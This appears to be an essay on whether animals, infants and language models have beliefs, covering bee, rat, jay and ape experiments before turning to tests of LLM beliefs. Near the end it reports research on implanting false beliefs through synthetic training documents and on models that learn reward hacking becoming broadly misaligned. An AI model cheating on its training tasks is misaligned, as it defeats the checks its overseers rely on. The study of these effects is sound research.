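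Carruthers finds better evidence of planning in jumping spiders, which aren't insects. Tarsitano and Andrew put spiders on a tower from which they could see prey. To reach it, a spider had to climb down and go up one of two poles, and in some trials a gap in the beams blocked one route. The spiders chose the two routes equally often when both were complete, but mostly chose the complete one when the other had a gap. Recordings of their gaze showed them scanning from the prey back along the beams, and starting again from the prey when they came to a gap.

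A simple rule could produce this choice: scan away from the prey, start again at any gap, and walk to the last pole you looked at. The spider wouldn't have to represent the whole route, but it would still have to remember which pole to climb. In a related experiment by Tarsitano and Jackson, the spiders couldn't see the prey again until the end of the hunt, yet some first walked away from it or passed the wrong trunk on their way to the right one. So even on the simplest explanation, something in the spider must guide it to a place it can no longer see.

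### The generality constraint

Although these experiments show that insects store and combine information, they don't show that the stored states are made of concepts. In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition for having concepts, known as the generality constraint. It requires that someone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full can also think that the kettle is full. If she couldn't, we would have reason to doubt that her thoughts contained separate ideas of a kettle and of being hot.

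Bees seem to fail this test. Outside the hive they navigate by the sun, but in the dark inside it they use gravity and smell. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, quote an example from Carruthers himself. A bee might be able to think that there is nectar 200 m north of the hive and that the brood chamber, where the young develop, is above it. But it might be unable to think that there is nectar 200 m north of the brood chamber, because it cannot combine the two kinds of spatial information.

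Carruthers's first answer, in 2004, was that a creature may be able to think something that it never does think. A bee looking for a new nest site probably never represents how far one possible site is from another, because only the distance from the present hive matters to it. Similarly, he says, people's beliefs imply that mountains are harder to eat than rocks, but nobody thinks about this unless they need a philosophical example. The comparison is weak, because a person can think about eating mountains as soon as someone mentions it, while perhaps nothing could prompt the bee to consider the distance between two possible sites. Carruthers admits that bees may be unable to make the inferences they would need.

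Carruthers later argues that Evans's generality constraint is too strong. He requires only that a creature that can think that *a* is *F* can combine each of these concepts with some of its others, not all of them. He thinks that people come close to unrestricted combination because they can suppose things they don't believe, as when a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. A creature would have little use for supposing things unless it already had beliefs to reason with, so this ability probably evolved after belief. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2009) goes further and claims that every well-motivated version of the constraint supports the view that invertebrates have concepts.

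People may not meet the strictest version of the generality constraint either. Clapp and Duhau point out that we know roughly what would make it true that Obama passed the health care bill, but not what would make it true that the health care bill passed Obama. Evans himself suggested that the constraint might be an ideal that human thought only approximates.

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, objects that Carruthers's weaker version is too easy to satisfy. A hard-wired module with a few representations that combine in a few fixed ways would satisfy it, even if the module could never use them for anything else. He also argues that a bee made of separate modules might have no single concept of yellow. If one module recognises yellow flowers and another recognises a yellow hive, the bee may be using two different abilities, whereas Evans required the same ability in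 both thoughts. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) likewise argues that minds made of many specialised modules, as Carruthers believes minds are, cannot satisfy the constraint.

Aguilera Dreyse's two colour modules are hypothetical, and the objection is weaker for navigation. A bee can represent the distance and direction of nectar, pollen, water, tree sap or a nest site, and it can use any of this information to decide where to fly. This is real recombination, though over a narrow range. Clapp and Duhau even suggest that the brood chamber example doesn't count against the bee. If the bee has one system for representing the outside of the hive and another for the inside, a thought that mixes the two isn't well formed in either system, so the bee breaks no rule by failing to think it. But this defence could excuse too much, because we could explain away any failure to combine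 two ideas by assigning them to different systems.

Creatures differ by degree in the range of combinations they can make, and a bee's range is much narrower than a person's. Whether a creature's representations have separable parts at all may still be a yes-or-no question. Tetzlaff (2006) argues in *Bee-ing There* that bees' representations do have such parts, because their systematic navigation supports the idea that bees have a kind of language of thought, an internal code whose symbols combine like words.

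Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, replies that systematic behaviour doesn't require such symbols. He cites a neural network that Jeffrey Elman trained on simple sentences in which "boy" appeared only as the subject. The network still predicted "boy" as a possible object after "the girl talks to", because it had learned that "boy" behaves like "girl", "man" and "woman". It stored what it had learned across the same set of connections, with no separate rule for each word. If a bee's brain works this way, the bee could recombine information without the discrete, structured beliefs that Carruthers requires.

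Calvo Garzón then argues that if Carruthers drops this requirement, he will have to grant minds to plants. The leaves of some plants turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and they keep doing so for up to four days without following the sun. Similarly, bees can estimate where the sun is at times of day when they have never seen it. But an internal clock and a stored angle could explain the leaves' movement, and the plant uses this information only to turn them. A bee uses its record of where the nectar is to fly there, to get home, and to decide whether to dance, so Carruthers can treat bees and plants differently even if neither has an internal language.

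## Experiments on animals and infants without language

Anthony Dickinson's standard is that an animal has beliefs and desires only if it represents what its own actions cause. Experimenters can test this more easily with rats than with bees. Other experiments have tested whether birds remember what was hidden where, whether infants expect hidden objects to continue existing, and whether apes keep track of someone else's mistaken belief.

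### Putting a rat off its food

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let the rats eat pellets and made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, as *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had received the pellets and the injections at separate times. Both groups could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to eat fewer pellets also pressed the lever less.

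The lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are unpleasant.

A habit would not change in this way. The lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* set out the usual account, in which a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and an action until the situation alone triggers the action. Because this strength depends on past rewards, a rat pressing out of habit should carry on until the lever delivers the food it now dislikes. If the rat presses less before then, we can explain this by what it believes pressing will produce and whether it still wants that. *Actions and Habits* (2018) therefore requires evidence of both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes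 it.

Rats can press a lever out of habit, continuing even when they would refuse to eat the pellet it delivers. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that this habit can form after about 360 rewards when rats are free to press throughout long sessions. But when pellets were available only during a 30-second tone, pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. Pressing became a habit if every tone brought at least one pellet, but not if only half of them did. Bouton suggests that rats attend less to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. He also found that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again. A rat can therefore press the same lever for a goal at one time and out of habit at another, and we cannot tell which by watching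 it press.

Adams and Dickinson's rats had eaten pellets again after the pellets first made them ill. It is therefore not quite right to say, as people sometimes do, that these experiments show a rat pressing less before it has tasted the food again. When Balleine and Dickinson later made rats ill only once, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without this extra taste.

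Balleine and colleagues proposed an explanation for the conflict. They trained 16 rats to earn sucrose by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or by doing the same actions in the reverse order. A single bout of illness reduced only the second action, the one just before the sucrose arrived. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. They concluded that a simpler conditioned response influences actions close to the food, while earlier actions depend on how much the rat has learned it likes the food. The earlier action is therefore better evidence of belief and desire. These results also show that a rat can keep working for food it will dislike, much as a person who got sick after eating oysters might order them again and discover only at the first mouthful that she can't stand them.

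Another explanation is that the lever reminds the rat of the food. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* attributes a proposal of this kind to Donahoe and colleagues. A rat might avoid a lever that brings disgusting pellets to mind without representing that pressing it produces them. To rule this out, Dickinson and colleagues (1996) gave rats a single pole that they could push left for one food or right for another. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The pole was the same for both directions, so a reminder from the pole could not explain the difference.

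Researchers still get the basic result with other methods. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of access to the flavour they had been working for than after the same access to a different flavour. The remaining dispute is over whether what the animals have learned is a belief or only an association. If a rat associates pushing left with a certain food, that association and the rat's current desires together determine what it does. Most of the reason for attributing beliefs to people is that their beliefs combine with their desires in the same way.

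### What jays remember about hidden food

Scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let jays hide peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and wax worms in the other. The jays preferred worms, but some had learned that worms go bad after about five days. These jays searched for worms first if they had hidden them four hours earlier, but for peanuts first if they had hidden the worms 124 hours earlier.

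The experimenters had removed all the food before the test, so the jays could not smell which worms were rotten. Forgetting doesn't explain the result either, because jays that had always found fresh worms still looked for worms after 124 hours. According to Tobias Starzak in *What it means when animals have beliefs* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2020), the best explanation is that the jays have beliefs about where the other food is and believe the worms have spoiled.

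A jay could also have learned a rule such as "after a long wait, avoid the places where you put worms". In 2003 an experiment by Clayton, Yu and Dickinson made this explanation less plausible. Their jays had learned that crickets are still fresh after one day but not after four. While the crickets were hidden, the experimenters gave the jays new information about how fast crickets rot, and the jays reversed their search preferences. A rule fixed at the time of hiding could not produce this change. The jays had combined a record of what they had hidden with something they learned later.

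The jays' memories may still be useful only for finding food. According to Ruhr University Bochum's announcement, jays that notice a rival watching them hide food later move it. That would be a second use for the same information, but the evidence for it is less secure. Van der Vaart and colleagues (2012) used a computer model to show that stress could lead birds to hide food again without any thought about thieves. Amodio and colleagues (2021) tested Eurasian jays and found little evidence that the birds protected their food according to what a rival could see or wanted. Neither finding affects the experiments on what jays remember.

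### What longer looking may mean

Infants cannot easily press levers or search for buried food, so psychologists often measure how long they look at an event. Baillargeon and DeVos (1991) showed infants of three and a half months a toy carrot sliding behind a screen and out at the other side. After the infants had seen this many times, the experimenters cut a window in the upper part of the screen. A short carrot would pass below the window, but a tall one should have appeared in it. Neither carrot appeared there, and the infants looked longer when the carrot was tall.

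A natural explanation is that the infants expected the tall carrot to continue to exist behind the screen, keep its height, and move across the gap. But infants might look longer just because a display is new or attracts them. Showing them both carrots before adding the window helps to control for this. So does an earlier version with toy rabbits, in which infants who first saw two identical rabbits, one at each side of the screen, no longer looked longer at the apparently impossible event. Two rabbits could produce that event without either crossing the window. These infants saw the same test display as the others, so its appearance alone doesn't explain the difference.

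These controls support the claim that infants represent hidden objects, though critics of similar experiments still attribute the longer looking to the infants' preferences for familiar or novel displays. It is less clear that the infants have beliefs. Until about eight months, most infants do not search for a toy they have just seen someone cover with a cloth, even though they can reach for toys they can see. A young infant's representation of a hidden object may affect where it looks without helping it get what it wants, in which case the infant lacks something that the jays have. Or the infant may have a belief but be unable to act on it, because lifting a cloth to reach a toy is too complicated for it to plan.

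### False beliefs in infants and apes

Other experiments test whether infants and apes understand that someone can be mistaken. An infant could fail such a test and still have beliefs, unless Davidson was right that a believer needs the concept of belief. The tests can also provide evidence for or against his claim that this concept requires language.

In an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), 15-month-olds watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box while she could not see. The infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the toy than if she reached into the one where she had left it. Southgate and colleagues (2007) recorded where two-year-olds looked before a woman acted. She saw a puppet put a ball in a box and then turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene. When she turned back, 17 of 20 children looked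 first towards where she should have thought the ball was. They could not have been looking for the ball itself, because it was no longer there.

The children may instead have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, a rule about behaviour that someone could use without any idea of what a belief is. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, describes better evidence. If an animal's call always makes its companions crawl under a bush, we have no reason to say that it wants them to think anything, since it may only want them to crawl. But if the call is about an object that they can eat, shelter under or use to crack nuts, they respond in all these ways, and the caller calls in order to get these different responses, the simplest account may be that it wants them to believe the object is there. Similarly, we would have more reason to say that an infant understands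 a false belief if it expected a mistaken person to search in the wrong place, point others to the wrong place, and be surprised on finding nothing. A single looking test doesn't show this range of expectations.

The findings have also become less certain. Several groups have failed to reproduce the anticipatory looks in toddlers, older children and even adults. Adults certainly understand that people can be mistaken, so if their eye movements don't show it, the method may be at fault. That would also make the original results with toddlers harder to trust.

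These failures led to a large study in many laboratories, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). The researchers tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months on a simpler question than false belief, which was whether their gaze shows that they expect different actions from someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't. The adults' gaze showed this difference, but the toddlers' did not show it as predicted. In pilot studies, though, toddlers had correctly anticipated what someone pursuing a goal would do.

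The study leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or had it but didn't show it in this task. It didn't test false belief, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiments. But if toddlers' anticipatory looks don't reliably show that they can tell knowledge from ignorance, we should be cautious about using such looks to show that they understand false beliefs. The evidence that infants understand false beliefs is currently too weak for an argument against Davidson to depend on it.

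Great apes have given positive results in similar tests. Krupenye and colleagues (2016) showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person in an ape costume hit a man and hid in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure moved to the other haystack, then left. The man returned with a stick. Of 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man should have thought his attacker was. In a second experiment, which used an object hidden in a box, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the place where the man should have thought the object was. If the apes had looked at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten in the first experiment and about one time in sixty in the second.

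Kano and colleagues (2019) then tested whether apes use their own experience to work out what someone else can see. Some apes had handled a barrier that blocked their view, and others had handled one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through from close up. Only the first group anticipated that a man behind such a barrier would search in the wrong place. Since both groups watched the man make the same movements, they must have used what they knew about the barrier. The result still fits a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. The ape studies are also small and depend on anticipatory looking, the measure that has caused problems in studies of toddlers.

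### How an infant becomes a believer

Nearly every infant grows into someone who undoubtedly has beliefs, so anyone who thinks that belief begins at a threshold should be able to say what changes in a child, and roughly when. This change is much easier to look for than the first organism in evolutionary history to have beliefs, because psychologists can test the same child repeatedly.

The experiments suggest several points at which belief might begin. Infants seem to represent hidden objects within a few months of birth but usually don't start searching for them until several months later. Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) gave young children a form of the devaluation test, with video clips instead of food. Children older than about two became less likely to choose the action that produced a clip they had grown bored with, but younger children did not. Children usually pass spoken false-belief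 tests at about four. If belief requires a state that can guide several kinds of action, it begins earlier than if it requires understanding that beliefs can be false. Anyone who argues for a threshold has to explain why one of these changes matters more than the others.

This does not rule out a threshold. Each ability may appear quite suddenly, and the fact that an infant will later have beliefs does not prove that it has them now. The argument is more persuasive because adults seem to keep some of the abilities they had as infants. An adult's sense that a ball is still behind the sofa may come from the same system that was working when she was six months old. If so, and if we call the system's output a belief in the adult, we need a reason to call it something else in the infant. Davidson could answer that the adult's state belongs to a network of other beliefs and the infant's does not.

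Starzak and Newen cite a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans did as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children on physical problems that required no language, though the children did better on social ones. Anyone who explains the children's success by their beliefs about where things are needs a reason not to explain the apes' success the same way. However, the apes could have solved the problems differently, so their equal scores don't prove that they had the same beliefs.

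### Two proposals for attributing beliefs to animals

Starzak and Newen suggest that a creature has beliefs to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- It has states that carry information, are not tied to any one response, and can combine with other information and with different desires.
- These states have some structure, usually with parts that represent objects, properties or substances.
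- It notices new information, can sort it into categories, and changes the states when new evidence calls for it.

The piping plover, a bird that nests on the ground, shows why the first condition matters. When a predator approaches the nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, so its behaviour isn't completely fixed. But it always gives the same display when it takes something near the nest for a predator. Learning has changed only what triggers the display, so Starzak and Newen don't count the bird's state as a belief.

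Starzak and Newen contrast this with rats in an eight-arm maze. The rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, they will find chocolate in the seventh at midday. This information has separate parts for the kind of food, the place and the time. Rats can learn new combinations of these parts, and can treat one maze as two systems with three relevant arms each. Starzak and Newen therefore attribute to the rat a belief about where and when it will find chocolate.

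On Starzak and Newen's account, states can be more or less like beliefs, even within one animal. Vervet monkeys have a fairly fixed way of escaping from each kind of predator but use information about social relations in many ways, so their representations of social relations are more like beliefs. Bennett reaches a different result, which depends on how varied the evidence for a predator is as well as on how the monkey responds. Carruthers requires beliefs to be completely separate from desires, but Starzak and Newen do not, and they think it more likely that this separation evolved gradually.

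Starzak and Newen's measure has more than one dimension, however. A jay's memory can last for days without causing the jay to do anything, so it is very independent of any immediate response, but it may be useful for only a few purposes. Starzak and Newen call such a state belief-like but do not say how to weigh its independence against its limited use. If we judged only by behaviour after devaluation, we could also underestimate what a rat knows, because it can know that a lever produces pellets and keep pressing it from habit after it has stopped wanting them.

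Eric Saidel gives a simpler criterion in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Animal Minds*, edited by Lurz (2009). He argues that beliefs and desires properly explain behaviour when the behaviour is directed at a goal and the agent can learn in relation to that goal. Human behaviour meets this criterion, and he argues on evolutionary grounds that some animal behaviour does too. He also thinks many scientific observations support this directly. He concludes that some animals truly have beliefs and desires.

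Whether Saidel is right depends on what counts as learning in relation to a goal. If forming a habit that usually brings the animal something it wants is enough, his criterion will include behaviour that we can explain by past rewards alone. If the animal must instead change what it does because it has learned something new about the goal or how to reach it, the rats that stopped pressing for unpleasant pellets are a good example. The evolutionary argument adds less support. We probably share some mechanisms with other mammals because we are related to them, but belief could still depend on something that appeared later, such as language, as Davidson thought.

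### That an animal has a belief and what it believes

Starzak and Newen reject two claims used to argue against animal beliefs: that we can attribute beliefs to an animal only if we can say exactly what it believes, and that we can never say this. They think we can find out whether an animal has beliefs by looking at whether it uses information flexibly across many situations, even before we know how to put that information into words.

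Starzak and Newen also argue that a description of a belief can be useful without being exact. In an example they take from Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says that he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Davy doesn't know his teacher's name, so he wouldn't describe his thought that way, but his mother's report still explains why he is crying. Descriptions of what a jay believes about worms may be approximate in the same way. Starzak and Newen also think we adjust such descriptions to the believer. When we say that a three-year-old believes her uncle is coming tomorrow, we don't assume she could define "uncle".

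Glock is more cautious. He points out that the words we use to describe animals' simple thoughts are connected to concepts the animals lack. If we say "the jay believes the worms have spoiled," we suggest that the jay could also wonder why they spoiled, and nothing in the experiments supports that. We can reduce the problem by saying only what the experiments have shown, for example that the jay no longer expects to find anything good to eat where it put the worms.

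Experiments can make a description of an animal's belief more precise. If a jay treated any soft food as it treats worms, we should not say that its belief is about worms in particular. An experimenter could test this by letting the jay hide a soft food that does not rot. But if an animal would behave the same way whichever of two descriptions was correct, experiments cannot show which one is. We may therefore never learn from experiments whether Malcolm's dog thinks of the oak as a tree or only as something cats climb.

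Even attributing any belief at all involves assumptions that a single experiment cannot test. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after experimenters have devalued its food may not believe that pressing produces the food, or it may believe this and still want the food. Heyes and Dickinson, who proposed devaluation as a test of belief and desire, accept that we cannot test one attribution of belief in isolation, because we can always save it by changing another assumption. Experimenters therefore check the other assumptions separately. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had been ill after eating pellets ate far fewer of them, yet pressed as much as healthy rats while the lever produced nothing. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the healthy rats. They had clearly stopped liking the pellets, so habit explains their earlier pressing better than a continuing desire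 for the pellets does.

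## Behavioural tests of belief in language models

Experimenters have to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it expects a lever to produce food. A language model can be asked directly what it expects, but its answer may have no connection to anything else it does. Researchers therefore ask a model how likely something is, ask it to make a choice that depends on that probability, and check whether the two responses are consistent.

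### Stated probabilities and choices

Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1 whatever the weather, and getting wet means a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 without the umbrella and 1 with it. If the model believes its estimate and aims to keep losses low, it should take the umbrella. It should do the same at any chance of rain above 25 per cent, since 0.25 × 4 = 1.

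If the model leaves the umbrella behind, its stated probability of rain may be unrelated to whatever guides its choices. It may instead believe the estimate but care less about getting wet than the stated payoffs imply, it may have made an arithmetic mistake, or its answers may vary at random. Taking the umbrella is also weak evidence of belief, because a model that chose by tossing a coin would take it half the time. If both questions come in the same conversation, the model can also make its choice fit the probability it has already given.

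In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by asking the two questions in separate conversations and testing two conditions that don't require knowing what the model wants. The first is that the model's choice gives no information about what is true beyond the probability it stated. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days. It takes an umbrella on 50 of them, and it rains on 45 of those. It also rains on 25 of the 50 days when the model leaves the umbrella at home. The estimates are accurate on average, since it rains on 70 of the 100 days. But it rains more often on the days when the model takes the umbrella, so the model has information about the rain that it didn't report.

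The second condition is that as the stated probability of rain rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are better in the rain.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. The models had to make a diagnosis, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though often by a small margin. Using a model's decision along with its stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and about 15 per cent for Llama. The models did better on the second condition. Their choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations, and clearly violated the condition only when Llama assessed children with fever.

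If a model passed both tests, we could describe it as a roughly rational agent that holds the beliefs it reports. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to refute the reports than to proving them, because a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

### One hidden number behind sixteen responses

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1, not as any single answer. This number affects many responses, each of which also varies at random. Smolin and Wilder ask whether an observer who infers the number from some of the responses can predict the rest.

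They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on three questions:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and medical history,
- whether a certain player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf, given what another player has seen, and
- whether people in one condition of a social science experiment scored higher on average than people in another.

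There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model gave 16 responses to every case. Three were estimates: a numerical probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions with two options. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four levels of risk in three ways. At one level, for example, the three prompts were an instruction to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least a third, a statement that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, and a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not. An agent that cares only about the expected result should switch options at a probability of one third in all three, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

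Smolin and Wilder used some of the cases to learn how each response varied with the hidden number, *z*. For a decision, they assumed that

log odds of choosing "yes" = *α* + *β* × log odds of *z*,

where *β* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. In new cases they inferred *z* from the three estimates and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success partly by concordance. If we take two cases in which the model responded differently, concordance is the probability that the predictions put them in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

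The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of presenting a decision, or to two of the three questions, and tested it on the remaining one. A single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of responses. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

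In 2025 Arka Pal and colleagues reported that models' stated confidence didn't match their bets. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a model with such a mismatch may still have a belief. Some weaker models needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule about screening. Their responses still rose and fell with a single hidden number, but the models didn't consistently treat it as a probability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined for this difference between bets and screening rules, showed little of it.

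Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, because they measured only how well attributing beliefs predicts responses. They also tested only single decisions about questions with two possible answers. The prompts asked models to reason before answering, so a model could work out a probability in writing and compare it with the required level. This makes agreement between estimates and decisions less surprising.

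A simple risk calculator could also pass the kidney disease test. If it turned a patient's age and medical history into a probability and compared this with each threshold, that one number would predict all its responses. Few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder's results therefore remove the objection that language models lack beliefs because their answers don't fit together, but they don't show that answers that fit together are enough for belief. The models can use a far wider range of evidence than the calculator, from medical records to accusations in a game, and Bennett would count this in their favour.

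Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to a model or to a particular conversation. They had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically about half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Responses in one conversation still helped predict responses in another, so conversations seem to begin with similar beliefs and then diverge.

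### Rewording the question

Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will usually give that answer however we word the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models' overall accuracy changes only modestly when researchers reword questions, but individual answers change much more. For example, a model could answer 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings, yet get as many as 40 of the 100 right under only one wording. A stable score on a test of knowledge is therefore weak evidence of stable beliefs.

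Probability estimates may be steadier. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), rewording left estimates effectively unchanged in 93.8 per cent of cases in one comparison and all cases in another. Putting the evidence first reduced these figures to 70.8 and 81.3 per cent. Contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction in at least 95.8 per cent of cases. We expect a belief to respond to evidence and not to wording, so these results fit belief fairly well, except for the effect of order.

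*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities language models gave in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1. Stronger models mostly obeyed these rules within one conversation. This could mean that a model has coherent beliefs within each conversation, or only that it adjusts each new number to fit those already in the text. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models also updated their probabilities inaccurately as evidence accumulated. People make similar mistakes, so this is weak evidence that models lack beliefs.

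A model can also rate two statements as similarly probable but hold one more firmly than the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how well a belief would survive changes in a model's other beliefs. Among statements a model rated as similarly probable, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject. If these states are beliefs, they vary in at least two ways, probability and stability, and a single number for a belief's strength would leave one of them out.

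### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can train a model to accept a false claim and then see how many of its other answers change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, usually training a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. In their most successful method, another model wrote tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents together with ordinary web text. They compared this method with stating the claim in the model's instructions and with directly editing the parts of the network that store a fact.

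They then gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. For the cake claim, these included writing software for a smart oven, answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The document-trained and instructed models generally applied the false claims, except for some of the most obviously false ones, while the edited models mostly did not.

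The first two groups responded differently when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer according to what they actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The instructed models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained models usually kept it unless it was blatantly false. Some of the document-trained models tried to persuade the other model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later method that trains a model to treat facts listed in its instructions as true. This works better than ordinary instructions, but the model still abandons the resulting beliefs when a user pushes back over several turns.

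One model had learned from documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. If models can have beliefs at all, this one may be in between believing and not believing the law, like Schwitzgebel's student Ellen.

These results show that a false claim can affect many kinds of answer, as we would expect of a belief if Davidson's holism is right. But the documents came from descriptions that also included implications of the claim, so some of the indirect answers may repeat what the documents said. Resistance to argument is also ambiguous evidence of belief, since a state that no evidence could change would be less like a belief.

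A trained-in attitude can affect what a model says without having the expected effect on what it learns later. Models that learn to cheat on training tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking, can start to behave badly in other ways. Telling them during this training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection by training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described it favourably, but they still became strongly misaligned after learning to do it. Only asking the models for their opinion would have led to the wrong conclusion that the method worked.

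### The case for beliefs, desires and intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein approach the question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by asking whether models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act as beliefs and desires would lead them to act. Goldstein and Levinstein answer yes to the first question, partly because small classifiers called probes can recover facts about the world from a network's activity. They leave the second question open.

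One objection is that a model only repeats text it has memorised. Goldstein and Levinstein reply with the example of a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its trainers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it, yet the network did just as well in those games as in the others. Another network, learning a form of arithmetic, first memorised its examples and failed on new problems, but later found a general method. These examples show that networks of this kind can do more than memorise, but not that a chatbot is doing so when it answers a particular question.

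*Assertion and Belief* (2026) describes a test of memorisation in chatbots. People find it odd to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is," even though both parts could be true. Nearly all the models judged such sentences as people do, and rewording them or adding material in the middle didn't make the models more likely to accept them. This is good evidence that the models weren't relying on memorised strings. But they may only have learned what sounds odd when a believer says it, and a system could learn that without believing anything.

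A related objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", trained only to predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. This reply seems right. Similarly, natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and animals that could represent their surroundings did better at both.

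The role-play objection is harder to answer. An actor playing a doctor can say that a patient has measles without believing it. A model might likewise be playing a helpful expert, in which case the beliefs we attribute to it belong only to the character. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) similarly treats these models as simulators of discourse and task performance.

A game of twenty questions illustrates the difference. A person who has secretly chosen a piano keeps it in mind while answering, but a model could answer every question consistently without having chosen anything, as long as some object fits all its replies. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses this game to distinguish two failures: contradicting an earlier answer, and switching to a different object while the answers stay consistent. Nobody could detect the second failure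 from the answers alone. The tests of probabilities and choices have the same limit, because a model playing a doctor well would also make decisions that fit the doctor's estimates.

Still, an actor needs beliefs of her own to play a part well, such as beliefs about what a doctor would say next. If a model used the same information whichever character it played, that would be a reason to attribute the information to the model. In Slocum and colleagues' comparison, the instructed models behaved much like actors, using a claim in ordinary tasks but dropping it when asked what they really believed. The document-trained models usually kept the claim even then. This counts against the simplest role-play explanation, although the training could have changed the character that the model plays by default.

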